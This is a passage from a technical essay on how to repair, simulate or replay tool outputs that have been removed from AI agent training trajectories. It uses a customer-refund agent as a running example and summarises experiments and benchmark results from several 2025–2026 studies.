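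A decision may depend on a removed output without repeating any value from it. With both dates hidden, the record doesn't show why the agent called `issue_refund`, so the model can only learn how often refunds occur. If nine in ten look-ups end in a refund, a model that has learned this frequency has a loss of 0.11 on each refund and 2.30 on each refusal. A developer who used this model's loss to find and delete the least supported turns would delete the refusals and keep the refunds, and the remaining records would teach the agent to refund everything.

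Dependent targets can also rely on one another. Even after the replacement, the model can copy the amount in the refund call from "refund 84.50" a moment earlier, and the decision follows from "four days late". Editing that sentence removes the basis for both, so the developer has to work through the record in order and check each target against the edited text before it.

### The repair procedure

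1. Index every value in each tool output. Store its type, the turn it came from, its placeholder and the other ways of writing it, such as "€84.50" or "84.5".
2. Search the agent's later turns for exact copies, reformatted copies and the results of simple calculations on the indexed values.
3. Classify each match as a copied or computed value. Have a person or a second model mark the decisions, which a search for values will miss.
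4. Repair every target that the edited record no longer supports. Rewrite a copied value as a reference such as `[AMOUNT_1]`, mask a computed value, and drop the turn if its decision has no visible reason left.
5. Search the finished record for original values that survived, in every form in the index.

In pseudocode:

```
for each tool output o_t:
    for each value v in o_t:
        index.add(forms(v), type(v), t, placeholder(v))

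for each agent turn a_s, in order:
    for each span that depends on outputs before a_s:
        if the edited text before the span supports it: keep it
        else if it is a copied value:   write its placeholder
        else if it is a computed value: make it vaguer, set its loss to 0
        else (a decision):              drop a_s and all later turns

if any form in the index survives: repeat the search
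```

Tool outputs are easier to index than ordinary documents because each value is usually in a named field. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a program that starts from the person whose data a service is already known to be handling, adds pattern matching and a name recogniser, and merges the results into consistent numbered placeholders. In a trajectory, the indexed fields can be the starting point instead of the known person, and pattern matching and the name recogniser are still useful for free text such as delivery notes.

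In *AgenticRoboRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide a tested set of rules for this search. They trained a language model to plan a robot's actions, using records from a larger model that could look things up in a memory store. The smaller model would have no such store, so they deleted the look-ups and their results. They then flagged any later turn that contained a keyword referring to the memory, repeated eight consecutive words from it, or included a number found only in a deleted result. The rule about numbers is also useful for the refund record. It would not flag the order number 4417, because the agent can still copy it from the user's request.

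These rules miss computed values such as "four days". To find them, a program can try differences between dates, sums and counts, or a developer can compute the gap $\Delta_j$, but the gap alone raises too many false alarms. On grid puzzles with a 4-billion-parameter model, Liu, He and colleagues found that a detector using only gaps caught 85% of the dependent sentences in held-out records, but only 2.5% of the sentences it flagged were dependent. The removed guidance had also made many acceptable plans more likely. Adding the model's internal representation of each sentence raised that share to 53%, and the detector still caught 76% of the dependent sentences. Their target was sentences that mention the guidance, so the rates for computed values could be quite different.

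A reference may also need to specify a format. If `[DATE_2]` appears in both a database query and a message, the query might need `2026-03-06` and the message "6 March". In *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026), a language model writes a clinical letter with placeholders, and a program then renders them as text. A trajectory could use `[DATE_2:long]` for the message, although this adds notation that the agent will never see in a real output.

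The final search has to cover more than the patterns used in the first search. *RAGAL* (2026), a support assistant for a government agency, draws on old support tickets in which its developers had replaced personal details. One pass made 64,701 replacements, and a check found no remaining text that matched its patterns. But in response to a test question, the assistant reproduced a technician's full name from a stored playbook. The developers had to extend their search to places where names tend to occur, such as the operator field of a log.

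### The refund record before and after repair

In the original refund record, eight pieces of the agent's text depend on tool outputs. The amount appears three times, the delay twice and the reference once. The decision to refund appears twice, once in words and once in the choice to call `issue_refund`.

After the developer replaces the outputs, three of the eight have no support: the first mention of the delay, the first mention of the amount, and the reference. The other five repeat these or follow from them. Some agent systems delete the model's earlier reasoning from the context before each new turn, as Liu, He and colleagues did in two of their three test environments. In such a system, a fourth would also lose its support: the delay in the closing message.

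| Version of the record | Of the eight, number in the loss | Number unsupported | Real content left in the agent's turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original outputs | 8 | 0 | Amount, delay, reference |
| Placeholders in the outputs, no repair | 8 | 3 | Amount, delay, reference |
| Values masked | 2 | 0 | Amount, delay, reference, as input only |
| Values rewritten as references, delay masked | 6 | 0 | The fact that the order was late |
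| Everything after the look-up dropped | 0 | 0 | None |
| Surrogates in outputs and turns alike | 8 | 0 | Length of the delay |

After masking, only the two forms of the decision count towards the loss. Training teaches the model to refund after the words "four days late", but not to work out the delay or pass on the amount. The values also remain in the model's input, so masking doesn't suit a developer who has to remove them from the training data.

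With references, the agent's turn becomes "Late, so refund `[AMOUNT_1]`", followed by a call with `[AMOUNT_1]`. The closing message says the order arrived late and gives `[AMOUNT_1]` and `[REF_1]`. The word "late" stays in the text but is excluded from the training loss, because the date placeholders don't show whether the order was late. The model can then learn what to do about a late order, provided that the data also contain orders that arrived on time and were refused a refund. It has to rely on its earlier training to tell whether an order was late.

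Surrogates need the least repair. If all dates in a record shift by the same interval and the amounts stay consistent, the later turns still follow from the outputs. Only some computed values need correcting, such as a total in a later message, which has to match the new amounts.

### Masking compared with rewriting

The *AgenticRoboRL* experiment is the closest to this choice, because the deleted memory results were tool outputs. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model completed 18.1% of 800 simulated episodes. Liu, Xu and colleagues raised this to 55.2% by training the model with every memory-dependent turn excluded from the loss. In a separate run, they had a language model rewrite the reasoning and text in those turns to remove mentions of the memory, and kept only the rewrites that a judge approved. Success in that run reached 64.6%.

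Part of the difference comes from the amount of training. Rewriting left 40,047 turns to learn from and masking left 27,110, so one pass through the data took 626 steps with rewriting and 424 with masking. After 438 steps, the rewriting run scored 60.2%, which reduces its advantage from 9.4 points to 5.0. That is about two standard errors on 800 episodes, not counting variation between training runs. Liu, Xu and colleagues also caution that the two versions differed in the number of turns covered as well as in wording, so the result does not isolate the effect of rewriting.

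A higher success rate could mean that the model learned content the developer wanted to keep out of the weights. The rewriting changed the prose but left the arguments of the robot's tool calls unchanged, including any that came from the memory. The test used the same tasks as the training, with different starting positions, so a model that had learned the memory's advice would do better. Liu, Xu and colleagues welcome this and note that the student can learn about the tasks from the teacher's records. In the refund record, the equivalent would be to rewrite the sentence about the amount but leave 84.50 in the call.

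In experiments by Liu, He and colleagues, masking did about as well as rewriting. They gave agents a skill, a set of written instructions in the context, and then trained the same models on the successful records with the skill removed. In one record, the agent wrote that it needed to create a file "according to the task guidance", which was no longer there. Between 18.3% and 75.4% of the successful records referred to the removed skill in this way, depending on the model and task. After training without repair, 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs also contained such references.

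Their repair either masks only the sentences with unsupported references or rewrites them with a language model. The tests covered household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of tasks completed and the second is the percentage of runs with an unsupported reference.

| Task and model size | No repair | Masked | Rewritten |
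|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 4 billion | 83.9 / 16.1 | 85.0 / 4.4 | 85.4 / 1.8 |
| ALFWorld, 9 billion | 82.8 / 33.9 | 85.8 / 1.8 | 83.6 / 2.6 |
| WebShop, 4 billion | 39.2 / 46.0 | 41.6 / 3.4 | 37.4 / 13.2 |
| WebShop, 9 billion | 46.8 / 12.2 | 47.0 / 1.0 | 49.2 / 0.8 |
| ARC-AGI-1, 4 billion | 13.25 / 15.75 | 16.75 / 1.25 | 9.75 / 1.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1, 9 billion | 27.5 / 37.25 | 29.5 / 10.25 | 29.5 / 6.0 |

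Each configuration had one training run, so the small differences in task success mean little. The fall in unsupported references, however, is large and consistent, and it depends on which sentences are masked. In the 4-billion-parameter WebShop setting, masking the same number of random sentences left the rate at 49.4%. Reducing the loss on the selected sentences, to no less than a quarter of its normal weight, left the rate at 28.4%, so developers who mask unsupported targets should mask them completely.

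The two papers are easier to reconcile when we compare how much each removed from the loss. The robot experiment excluded about a third of all turns, along with their tool calls. On the 4-billion-parameter model's records, Liu, He and colleagues masked at most 1.21% of the tokens in the loss and left every action in. Rewriting probably helped the robot planner largely because it brought so many turns back into training. A developer who masks individual values should therefore lose much less training data than one who masks every turn containing a value. But an agent can do without the aside "according to the guidance", whereas it needs to learn to pass on the amount in a refund call, so a reference or surrogate is likely to be better than a mask for copied values.

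Neither experiment tested agents with the deleted text restored. The robot planner was used without memory and the other agents without a skill, so their training context matched their later context in this respect. An agent trained on placeholders, however, sees real outputs when it is used. The experiments are good evidence that unsupported text in training carries over into what a model writes, but they don't measure whether the model would ignore a real amount.

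Rewriting also costs more than masking. For 2,281 puzzle records, it cost about $1,378 to have a large model check every turn and rewrite the faulty ones. When the trained detector chose the sentences, rewriting cost $165 and masking needed no paid model calls, after a one-off $464 to label data for the detector. Exact copies in a refund record are cheaper still to repair, because ordinary code can replace them. Computed values and free-text explanations are the expensive cases.

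As a simpler alternative to repair, Liu, He and colleagues told the agent that produces the records not to mention what the developer planned to remove. On 1,000 household tasks, the share of runs with a reference that would lose its support rose from 38.9% to 51.9%, and some agents referred to the instruction itself. Later reinforcement learning didn't solve the problem either. After 60 updates that rewarded only task success, models trained on unrepaired records still made unsupported references at 69% to 86% of their earlier rate. A reward for correct refunds would penalise an invented amount in the call, but not an invented delay in the message to the customer.

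### Dropping turns or whole records

Dropping only the refund turn would leave `[REF_1]` as the answer to a call that no longer exists. The developer can instead keep the turn as context and exclude it from the loss, as Liu, Xu and colleagues did with some of their turns, or cut the record at that point.

Evidence from a different kind of cut suggests that training on an incomplete record can be worse than leaving it out. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, used records of GPT-5 at work to train agents to do machine-learning research. About 35% of the runs exceeded their limit of 32,768 tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on the complete runs did consistently better than the same model trained on a larger set that also included the long runs, shortened to fit.

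Unsupported targets are unlikely to explain this result. If the runs were shortened by cutting their endings, as is usual, every remaining action still had all the earlier outputs in its context. The runs would have lacked only the later debugging and the final submission. The result therefore applies to the last branch of the repair procedure, where dropping everything after a look-up leaves a record of an agent calling `get_order` and stopping. In that case, discarding the whole record is probably better.

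Dropping turns that relied on removed content skews the training data in a way that a count of the surviving records doesn't show. The turns with the most unsupported targets are the ones in which the agent made most use of what it read, for example by comparing dates, noticing a missing payment or changing course after an error. Dropping them leaves the runs in which the output hardly mattered, and training on those does little to teach a model to use outputs. It would be sensible to compare the kept and dropped records before training, for instance by the share of refusals in each, and to repair the rarer kind by hand.

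### Placeholder strings in messages to users

Rewriting with references creates its own problem, because the model is now trained to write `[AMOUNT_1]`. The developer hopes that it will learn to copy whatever is in the amount field, so that it writes 84.50 when the field contains 84.50. But if the first amount in every record is `[AMOUNT_1]`, the model can get the same low loss by always writing that string, regardless of what the field contains. In use, it might then tell a customer "I have refunded `[AMOUNT_1]`", or send the string to the payment system, which would reject it. Varying the numbers between records, with `[AMOUNT_7]` in one and `[AMOUNT_3]` in the next, should make copying the easier rule to learn, though nobody appears to have tested this.

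No published case appears to show an agent doing this because of placeholders in its training trajectories. In most known cases, the model had placeholders in its input. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) measured how models handle documents in which a program has replaced the names with placeholders. On one set of Russian documents, a Qwen model wrote 85 placeholders that the program had never issued, and a Gemma model wrote none. On another set, both models invented placeholders. Most of the saved examples were `[ORG_2]`, which the model used for an organisation that the document did not name. Evidently, a model that has seen `[ORG_1]` can continue the series.

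In *RAGAL*, the same tendency was welcome. With placeholders in the old tickets, the assistant wrote general templates where it had previously copied another person's details into its answers, and its evaluation scores improved. A technician can fill in a template, but a customer waiting for a refund reference needs the reference itself. Chat Data's *Launch*, a chatbot vendor's product announcement, describes tokens such as `PERSON_7299dd` in conversations as "ugly", and the paraphrasing prompt in *DP-Fusion* (2025) instructs the model never to output the placeholders.

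An older result may come closer to showing a trained habit. *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023) tested whether models could fill in hidden names. On Wikipedia text, most wrong answers were blanks or the mask symbol itself. On court rulings, many were single letters such as "X", which courts commonly use in place of names. The models may have learned to use these letters from other rulings or copied them from the text they were given, so the result only suggests that redaction marks can become a model's default answer.

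One way to prevent the habit is to leave the placeholders in the agent's turns but exclude them from the loss. *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned on text without identifiers in two ways, replacing each direct identifier either with an "X" that counted toward the loss like ordinary text or with a padding token that did not. For the refund agent, excluding `[AMOUNT_1]` from the loss would stop the model learning to write it, but would also remove the practice in passing an amount from one tool to the next. A compromise is to exclude placeholders from the loss in messages to users, where a stray one does the most visible harm, but include them in tool calls, where the program that runs the call can catch a bracketed string before it goes further.

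## Filling the gap with simulated or replayed outputs

Repair makes a record with placeholders consistent, but the agent still never reads two dates and works out that the order was late. To give it that practice, the developer can put a complete, readable output back into the record. A simulator, usually another language model, can write a new output, or a program can replay a stored one. Surrogate values also keep an output readable, but making them requires the real output, which a simulator doesn't need.

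### How a simulator writes an output

For each call, the simulator receives the tool's description $d$, the agent's call with its arguments $a_t$, the earlier calls and their results $h_t$, and often a summary of the task's current state $s_t$. It then writes an invented output $\hat{o}_t$:

$$\hat{o}_t \sim S(\,\cdot \mid d,\ a_t,\ h_t,\ s_t)$$

The description of `get_order` lists its fields and their types, which determines the format of the output. Earlier results matter when the agent repeats a call. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of the earlier calls and replies for a task in the simulator's prompt, and the simulator reuses a reply if a new call means the same as an old one. After training, the list held about 30 entries per task on average, so it fitted in the prompt without a search program.

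Reusing a reply is wrong once the agent has changed something. If it looks up order 4417 again after the refund, the order should now appear as refunded. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that handles this with a state summary, a short text that it updates after every call and reads before writing the next output. The simulator also checks each call before answering it and returns an error message if the call is invalid. In a test on single calls, it caught every syntactic error, such as a missing argument. It caught only 63% to 71% of arguments that had the right type but the wrong meaning, such as a company's name where the tool expects a stock ticker.

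The stored agent turns may not fit the new output. Suppose the simulator invents an order that arrived a day early.

| Turn | Stored record | Regenerated record |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | Refund order 4417 if it was late | Refund order 5820 if it was late |
| $a_1$ | `get_order` for 4417 | `get_order` for 5820 |
| $o_1$ | Anna Lindqvist, promised 2 March, delivered 6 March, 84.50 | Tomas Reyes, promised 14 June, delivered 13 June, 37.90 |
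| $a_2$ | `issue_refund` with 84.50 | Message: the order came a day early, so no refund is due |
| $o_2$ | R-9031 | |
| $a_3$ | Message with the reference | |

Keeping the original refund call would train the agent to refund an early order. A model therefore has to rewrite every later turn based on the invented output. It can do so turn by turn, with the simulator producing the output of each new call, as in reinforcement learning.

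Alternatively, one model can write both the agent's turns and the tool outputs in a single pass. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach, called Simia, to produce fine-tuning data. The model is given the tool specifications, the policy rules, the required format and one example trajectory, called a seed. It invents a new task and writes the user's messages, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and their outputs until the task is finished. A program then repairs broken formatting and discards trajectories that call tools not on the list. These checks would not catch an agent that misreads an invented date, so a developer should recompute date comparisons in ordinary code.

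Regeneration can also hide what share of the shop's real look-ups end in a refund, which editing tool outputs cannot do. The developer can decide before generating each record whether the order will be late and tell the simulator, so the share in the new records doesn't reflect the shop's own deliveries. Without that instruction, the simulator will probably follow the seed, and seeds that end in refunds will mostly produce late orders.

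### Results of training on simulated outputs

Li and colleagues used GPT-5 and o4-mini to expand about 5,000 seeds from airline and retail customer service into 90,000 simulated trajectories, and trained only on the agent's tokens. They tested the trained agents on τ²-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and calls working tools that read and change a database. The scores are average percentages of tasks completed.

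| Model | Before training | Trained on the seeds | Trained on simulated trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 14.7 | 30.4 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 23.8 | 35.7 | 49.3 |

Much of the simulated data's advantage over the seeds could come from its being eighteen times as large. But with 5,000 trajectories of each kind, the 7-billion-parameter model still did better on τ²-bench after training on the simulated ones. It did about equally well with either kind on two other groups of benchmarks.

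This comparison gives some evidence about whether agents read tool outputs, because an agent that ignored a price or an order's status would often leave the database in the wrong state. It doesn't replace the missing experiment on placeholders, since the outputs were readable in both versions. The simulating models also wrote the agent's turns, so the trained model may have improved because those turns contained better decisions, not because of the outputs.

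In *GTM*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated only the tools. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on generated examples covering more than 20,000 tools, then used it in place of real tools during reinforcement learning. For search and retrieval, they tested the resulting agents with the real tool.

Training with a simulated web search service raised the agent's score from 0.328 to 0.418, compared with 0.424 for an agent trained on the real service. Each training step took 105 seconds instead of 661. Ren and colleagues also simulated a tool that retrieves passages from a document collection, after removing similar tools from the simulator's training data, and this worked less well. Accuracy rose from 0.21 to about 0.40 over 100 steps with the real tool, but with the simulated one it reached 0.34 by step 40 and then collapsed, which they attribute to accumulating errors. Agents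 that trained with the simulator for the first 30 steps and the real tool for the remaining 70 reached about the same final accuracy as those that used the real tool throughout.

Even the search result has a limitation, because the simulator received the correct answer to each question during training and based its output on it. The agent therefore probably met few searches that found nothing useful. A simulator for `get_order` doesn't need a correct answer, since any consistent order will do, but if its prompt says that the customer wants a refund, it could similarly tend to return orders that qualify for one.

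The evidence on how capable a simulator must be looks contradictory at first. Lyu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on 5,000 tasks and found that a simulator with 235 billion parameters was no better than one with 30 billion. In Simia, however, training on trajectories from GPT-5 gave scores of 40.2% on the retail tasks and 30% on the airline tasks, while training on the same number of trajectories from o4-mini gave 28.7% and 20%.

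Lyu and colleagues' simulator wrote only the replies of invented tools, so there was no real behaviour for a larger model to match more closely. In Simia, the model also wrote the agent's turns, where a better model makes better decisions. A developer who regenerates records can therefore probably use a smaller model to simulate the tools, but not to write the agent's turns.

Lyu and colleagues also found that the wording of the task mattered. Their full method raised Qwen3-8B's score on the τ²-bench retail tasks from 32.5% to 57.2%. The score was only 35.3% when the training requests spelled out the whole workflow and left the agent nothing to ask, and 38.2% when the model trained only on maths and search problems. In the full method, the agent got the missing details from a simulated user, not from tools, but the same reasoning should apply to tool outputs. If the request already says that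 the order was four days late, the agent gets no practice in reading the `get_order` result, even if that result is readable.

### Where simulated outputs differ from real ones

Zhang and colleagues measured Gecko's accuracy indirectly. They had a language model judge whether GPT-4o had solved a set of multi-step tasks, first using outputs from the real tools and then using simulated ones. The judge accepted 96.7% of the correct solutions with real outputs and 91.3% with simulated ones. In both cases, it rejected 87.5% of the wrong solutions. A developer who used such a judge to filter training records would discard 8.7% of the good ones with simulated outputs, compared with 3.3% with real outputs, and would keep one in eight of the bad ones either way.

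Gecko lets an agent rehearse its calls before making them with real tools. An invented flight booking is wrong for that use, so Zhang and colleagues let the read-only tools in τ²-bench query the actual databases. Training data, by contrast, doesn't have to match a particular booking. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents using an 8-billion-parameter model to simulate the tools, the user and the judge. They argue that a simulated weather report for Seattle need not be true, provided that the agent learns to choose the tool, pass the right city and date, read the returned fields and answer consistently. Their argument is persuasive for the refund example, where the refund only has to follow from the order in the record.

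A tool's behaviour is harder to invent than its data. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built two simulators of Lark, a workplace application with chats and calendars. One was based only on the documentation. For the other, they called the real server from test accounts, including some deliberately broken calls, and a language model used the responses to write a simulation program. They then compared both simulators with 50 recorded calls, of which 25 had succeeded on the real server and 25 had failed.

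| Simulator | Successful calls it accepted | Failed calls it rejected | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |
| Recorded calls | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |

The simulator given only the documentation rejected more than half of the valid calls, which Wang and colleagues attribute to made-up constraints. Its error messages were also generic, whereas the real server returns specific codes. If the shop's `issue_refund` returns a code meaning that the refund period has closed, the agent should tell the customer so and stop. An agent trained on "request failed" instead can only learn to try again or apologise. Fifty calls to one server are a small sample, and Wang and colleagues used their simulator to build a benchmark, not to train agents. Still, the result is a good reason not to simulate errors from documentation alone.

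Ren and colleagues deliberately generated errors for only four kinds of faulty call: a wrong data type, a missing argument, an extra argument and an unsuitable value. Their list doesn't include time-outs, empty results or outdated records, which an agent also has to deal with when its call was correct.

Simulated errors can also be more informative than real ones. When Li and colleagues trained agents on office tasks with reinforcement learning, the real environment returned a fixed failure message, while the simulator explained, for example, that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. Agents trained with the simulator completed 64.7% of two-application tasks and 34.5% of three-application tasks, compared with 60.8% and 28.6% for agents trained in the real environment. The fuller explanations evidently didn't reduce overall success, but the scores don't show whether the agents handled terse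 errors as well as helpful ones.

Invented data can also be too tidy. In one example from Li and colleagues, the simulator had to supply customer details missing from its reference trajectory, and it produced an email address at example.com and the street address 123 Main St, New York. As with Sadani and Kumar's language-model surrogates, the developer should supply varied values rather than let the model choose them.

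### Replaying stored outputs

Replay gives the agent an output that a real tool returned earlier. If the developer trains on an unchanged stored trajectory, replay just means leaving the original outputs in place. It becomes a separate method when the agent makes new calls during training and the developer doesn't want to run the tools again.

In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a strong language model explore 993 tools on 240 public servers. They stored each call with its result and built tasks whose answers came from those results. During training, a program compares each new call with the stored calls and returns the saved output if the arguments are identical. If the arguments are only similar, a language model returns a saved output unchanged, writes a new one based on the saved outputs, or returns an error.

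Of the 124,765 calls in evaluation runs, 51.5% received a byte-for-byte copy of a real output, 13.8% received generated text and 34.7% received an error. Excluding errors, 78.9% of outputs were copies. The program rejects any call too far from the stored ones, so a real server might have answered some of the calls that produced errors. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting such calls may narrow the agent's behaviour towards the paths already explored. They also report that 66.8% of calls in failed runs differed greatly from anything in the store, which suggests that many of the errors were warranted.

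Agents trained this way also improved on live tools. Lu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model went from 49.1% to 62.7% on the τ²-bench retail tasks and from 40% to 60% on a set of file-system tasks. The researchers did not train a comparable agent on purely simulated outputs, so it is unclear how much the realism of the replayed outputs contributed to these gains.

The shop's order system would be difficult to replay. It requires a login and keeps memory between calls, and Firefly accepts only servers that do neither. If the agent looks up order 4417, refunds it and looks it up again, a replay of the first lookup would still show the order as not refunded. If the agent tries a tool that the original agent never called, there is no recorded output to return.

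Replay also leaves the original content in the training data. One Firefly task asks whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and the expected answer includes the years 1994 and 1997. Training rewards the agent for writing those years, whether it read them or remembered them. Memorising those dates is harmless, but in the shop's records the equivalent would be a customer's name or refund reference. A developer could replace such details with surrogates in the store before training, but every later replay would have to use them consistently.

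Real content can also return through a simulator. When Li and colleagues simulate a customer-service tool for reinforcement learning, they prompt the simulator to include any related results from a reference conversation. Their fine-tuning prompt also contains a complete seed, and they describe no check for values copied from it. If the seeds are real customer records, the developer should redact them before generating new trajectories, and then search those trajectories for any real values that remain.

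### What each option keeps out of the weights

The main options deal with the reasons for removing tool outputs as follows. All of them still need a loss mask over the tool outputs.

| Option | Private data | Licensed content | Outdated facts | Practice in reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with documentation and an invented seed | Kept out, unless the simulator has memorised it | Kept out, unless the simulator has memorised it | Recorded facts kept out, but invented or old ones may replace them | Yes, but with generic errors |
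| Simulator with a real trajectory in its prompt | May return | May return | May return | Yes, often in a more realistic format |
| Simulator program built from calls on test accounts | Kept out, if the accounts hold only invented people | May return through the recorded calls | Recorded facts may return | Yes, with realistic errors |
| Replay of original outputs | Stays | Stays | Stays | Yes, but with errors for unfamiliar calls |

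The exception for memorised content matters because a simulator uses its own knowledge to fill in whatever its prompt lacks. If a tool is supposed to return a famous singer's birthplace, the simulator may supply the right town from memory, and an agent that also knows it can answer correctly without reading the output. This risk is probably greatest when the same model is both agent and simulator. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B trained in an environment that it also simulated. It still improved on most of their benchmarks, which suggests that it learned something useful about calling tools, but those scores don't measure reading separately. A simple precaution is to have ordinary code draw the dates and amounts at random and pass them to the simulator, so that the agent can't guess them.

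Invented facts can do harm when they are about real things. If Tomas Reyes is an invented person, it does no harm for the model to memorise that he paid 37.90. An invented maximum dose for a real medicine is dangerous, because the agent may copy it into an answer that counts towards the loss. For a tool that returns doses, the developer should invent the medicine as well, or keep the true values if privacy and licensing allow.

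If the shop can run a test copy of its own order system, this is better than using a language-model simulator. It can fill the copy with invented customers and randomly chosen orders, then record agents using it. The outputs have the right formats and error codes because they come from the real code, an order looked up again after a refund shows the refund, and the data contains no real customers. Setting this up takes the engineering work that simulators are meant to avoid, and a developer who only has access to someone else's database can't do it.

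## What a model learns when placeholders stand where results were

A developer who can't run a test copy of the tool and doesn't trust a simulator may train on placeholders anyway. Simple probability is enough to work out what a model can learn from such records, but not what the agent will do once real outputs return, and the evidence on that is indirect.

### The refund decision without the dates

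Suppose the shop has 1,000 stored look-ups. In 700 of them the order was late and the agent refunded it, and in the other 300 the agent declined. If the real outputs are kept, the dates determine every decision, so a model that compares them can predict each one with almost no loss.

Now suppose the developer puts the fixed marker `[TOOL OUTPUT]` in place of every result. Apart from details such as the order number, all 1,000 records look the same up to the decision, so the model has to give each of them the same probability $p$ of a refund. Its average loss, in bits, is

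$$L(p) = -0.7\log_2 p - 0.3\log_2(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest where $0.7/p = 0.3/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.7$ and a loss of 0.88 bits, not far below the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. A model can do better only by memorising which order numbers ended in a refund, which is the absorption the developer wanted to prevent.

An agent that carried this into deployment and always took the likelier action would refund every order and be right 70% of the time. If it sampled its actions according to their probabilities, it would be right $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. The agent that always refunds would pay out on all 300 orders that it should decline. The agent that samples would pay out on about 210 of those and refuse refunds to about 210 customers whose orders were late.

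The same reasoning works for any placeholder. Write $o$ for the real output, $\tilde{o}$ for what replaces it and $a$ for the stored agent's action. The best prediction is an average of the original decisions over all the outputs that the placeholder could stand for:

$$p(a \mid \tilde{o}) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid \tilde{o})\, p(a \mid o)$$

With a more detailed placeholder, the model averages over a narrower set of cases. If 100 of the 300 refusals followed a look-up that found no order, a status line such as `no record returned` lets the model predict those 100 with certainty. The average uncertainty falls from 0.88 to 0.69 bits, and always choosing the likelier action is right 80% of the time. Surrogate dates that keep the order of the real dates reduce the uncertainty to zero.

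The guess can come before the refund call, because most agents reason before they act. Once the agent has written "late", the call to `issue_refund` is easy to predict, so the 0.88 bits fall on the word "late" instead. Masking that word, as in the repair of computed values, removes the guess but gives the model no practice in comparing dates.

This is a known problem in imitation learning, where a student model copies a teacher. In the shop's records, the teacher is the agent that read the real dates. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives an example in which the teacher knows which door hides a reward and opens it immediately. A student that sees only closed doors can't learn which one to open by watching, so it learns the average of the teacher's behaviour, which can amount to choosing at random. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) applies the idea to language-model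 agents and describes how a teacher performs better, but becomes harder to copy, the more it uses information the student lacks.

*RAIL* (2026) trains such students while restricting the teacher to information the student also has. Repairing or regenerating the later turns of stored trajectories imposes a similar restriction.

In a small experiment, removing earlier tool calls and their results from the context made a model less accurate at predicting the next call. Reddy B, Chatterjee and Bhatta (2026), in *Trajectory Supervision for Continual Tool-Use Learning in LLMs*, fine-tuned two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogues from the API-Bank benchmark. The version with the earlier calls and results got 56.9% of calls exactly right, and the version without them got 39.2%.

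Removing the history hurt tool choice most. In 440 test calls, the version without the history named the wrong tool 102 times and the version with it 12 times, although the version with the history produced more malformed or missing calls (101 against 45). This is a reason not to assume that an agent can choose its tools without seeing results, but Reddy B and colleagues removed the earlier calls as well as the outputs, so the model also couldn't see which steps it had already taken. They ran each version only once, and they trained the version with the history on 25% more tokens.

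In these examples, the student never gets the missing information. API-Bank's earlier results were absent from both training and the test, so the experiment did not test a mismatch between training and deployment. The refund agent, however, sees the dates once it is deployed, so the figures of 70% and 58% apply to it only if it keeps acting as though the dates were missing.

### Two predictions about real outputs

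One prediction is that training on many records with placeholders teaches the model to decide without using tool outputs, so outputs in general influence its actions less, even when they contain real data such as dates. In the extreme case, the agent is open-loop and follows its usual plan whatever the tool returns.

The rival prediction is that the model will act blindly only after a placeholder. It learns that a refund follows `[TOOL OUTPUT]` 70% of the time. Real outputs don't contain that marker, so the model would read them as well as it did before training.

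Both predictions fit the training data equally well, because every record contains the marker. The loss curve therefore gives no clue as to which one is true. A deliberately simple model shows how either could come about. Let the probability of a refund depend on a score $z$:

$$p(\text{refund}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + c\,m + w\,x$$

Here $x$ is 1 if the output shows a late order, −1 if it shows an order that arrived on time, and 0 if it shows no dates. The term $m$ is 1 if the output is the marker and 0 otherwise. The weight $w$ is how strongly the agent responds to dates, and $b$ is its tendency to refund regardless of the output. Suppose $b$ and $c$ start at 0 and $w$ starts at 3. The agent then refunds 95% of late orders and 5% of those that arrived on time.

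Each record changes a weight in proportion to the term that weight multiplies. In a record with the marker, $x$ is 0, so $w$ stays at 3. Training raises $b$ and $c$ together until they add up to 0.85, which gives a refund probability of 0.7, and each ends up at about 0.42. When real dates return, $m$ is 0, so $c$ drops out but $b$ remains. The agent now refunds 7% of punctual orders instead of 5%. An agent that started out reading dates poorly, with $w$ at 1, goes from 27% to 36%. The marker therefore leaves the agent's ability to read dates intact but adds a slight bias towards the more common action, which harms a poor reader more.

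Shuffled outputs have a very different effect. If each record contains another order's dates, an agent with a high $w$ makes confident predictions that are often wrong. Training lowers $w$ to reduce the loss, and with enough training $w$ reaches 0. This is the purest form of general weakening, in which the agent refunds 70% of orders whatever their dates.

The toy model therefore predicts that an uninformative output does little damage to reading if it is constant and a lot if it looks like a real one. This only justifies testing the idea, because a real network doesn't store its reading skill in a separate number. The same weights process markers and dates, so adjusting them to fit the marker can also change how the network handles dates. Another difficulty is that the term $b$ covers everything that training and use have in common, including the text that introduces each tool output. If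 the agent learned a habit tied to that text, the habit would persist in use.

### Losing a skill and failing to gain one

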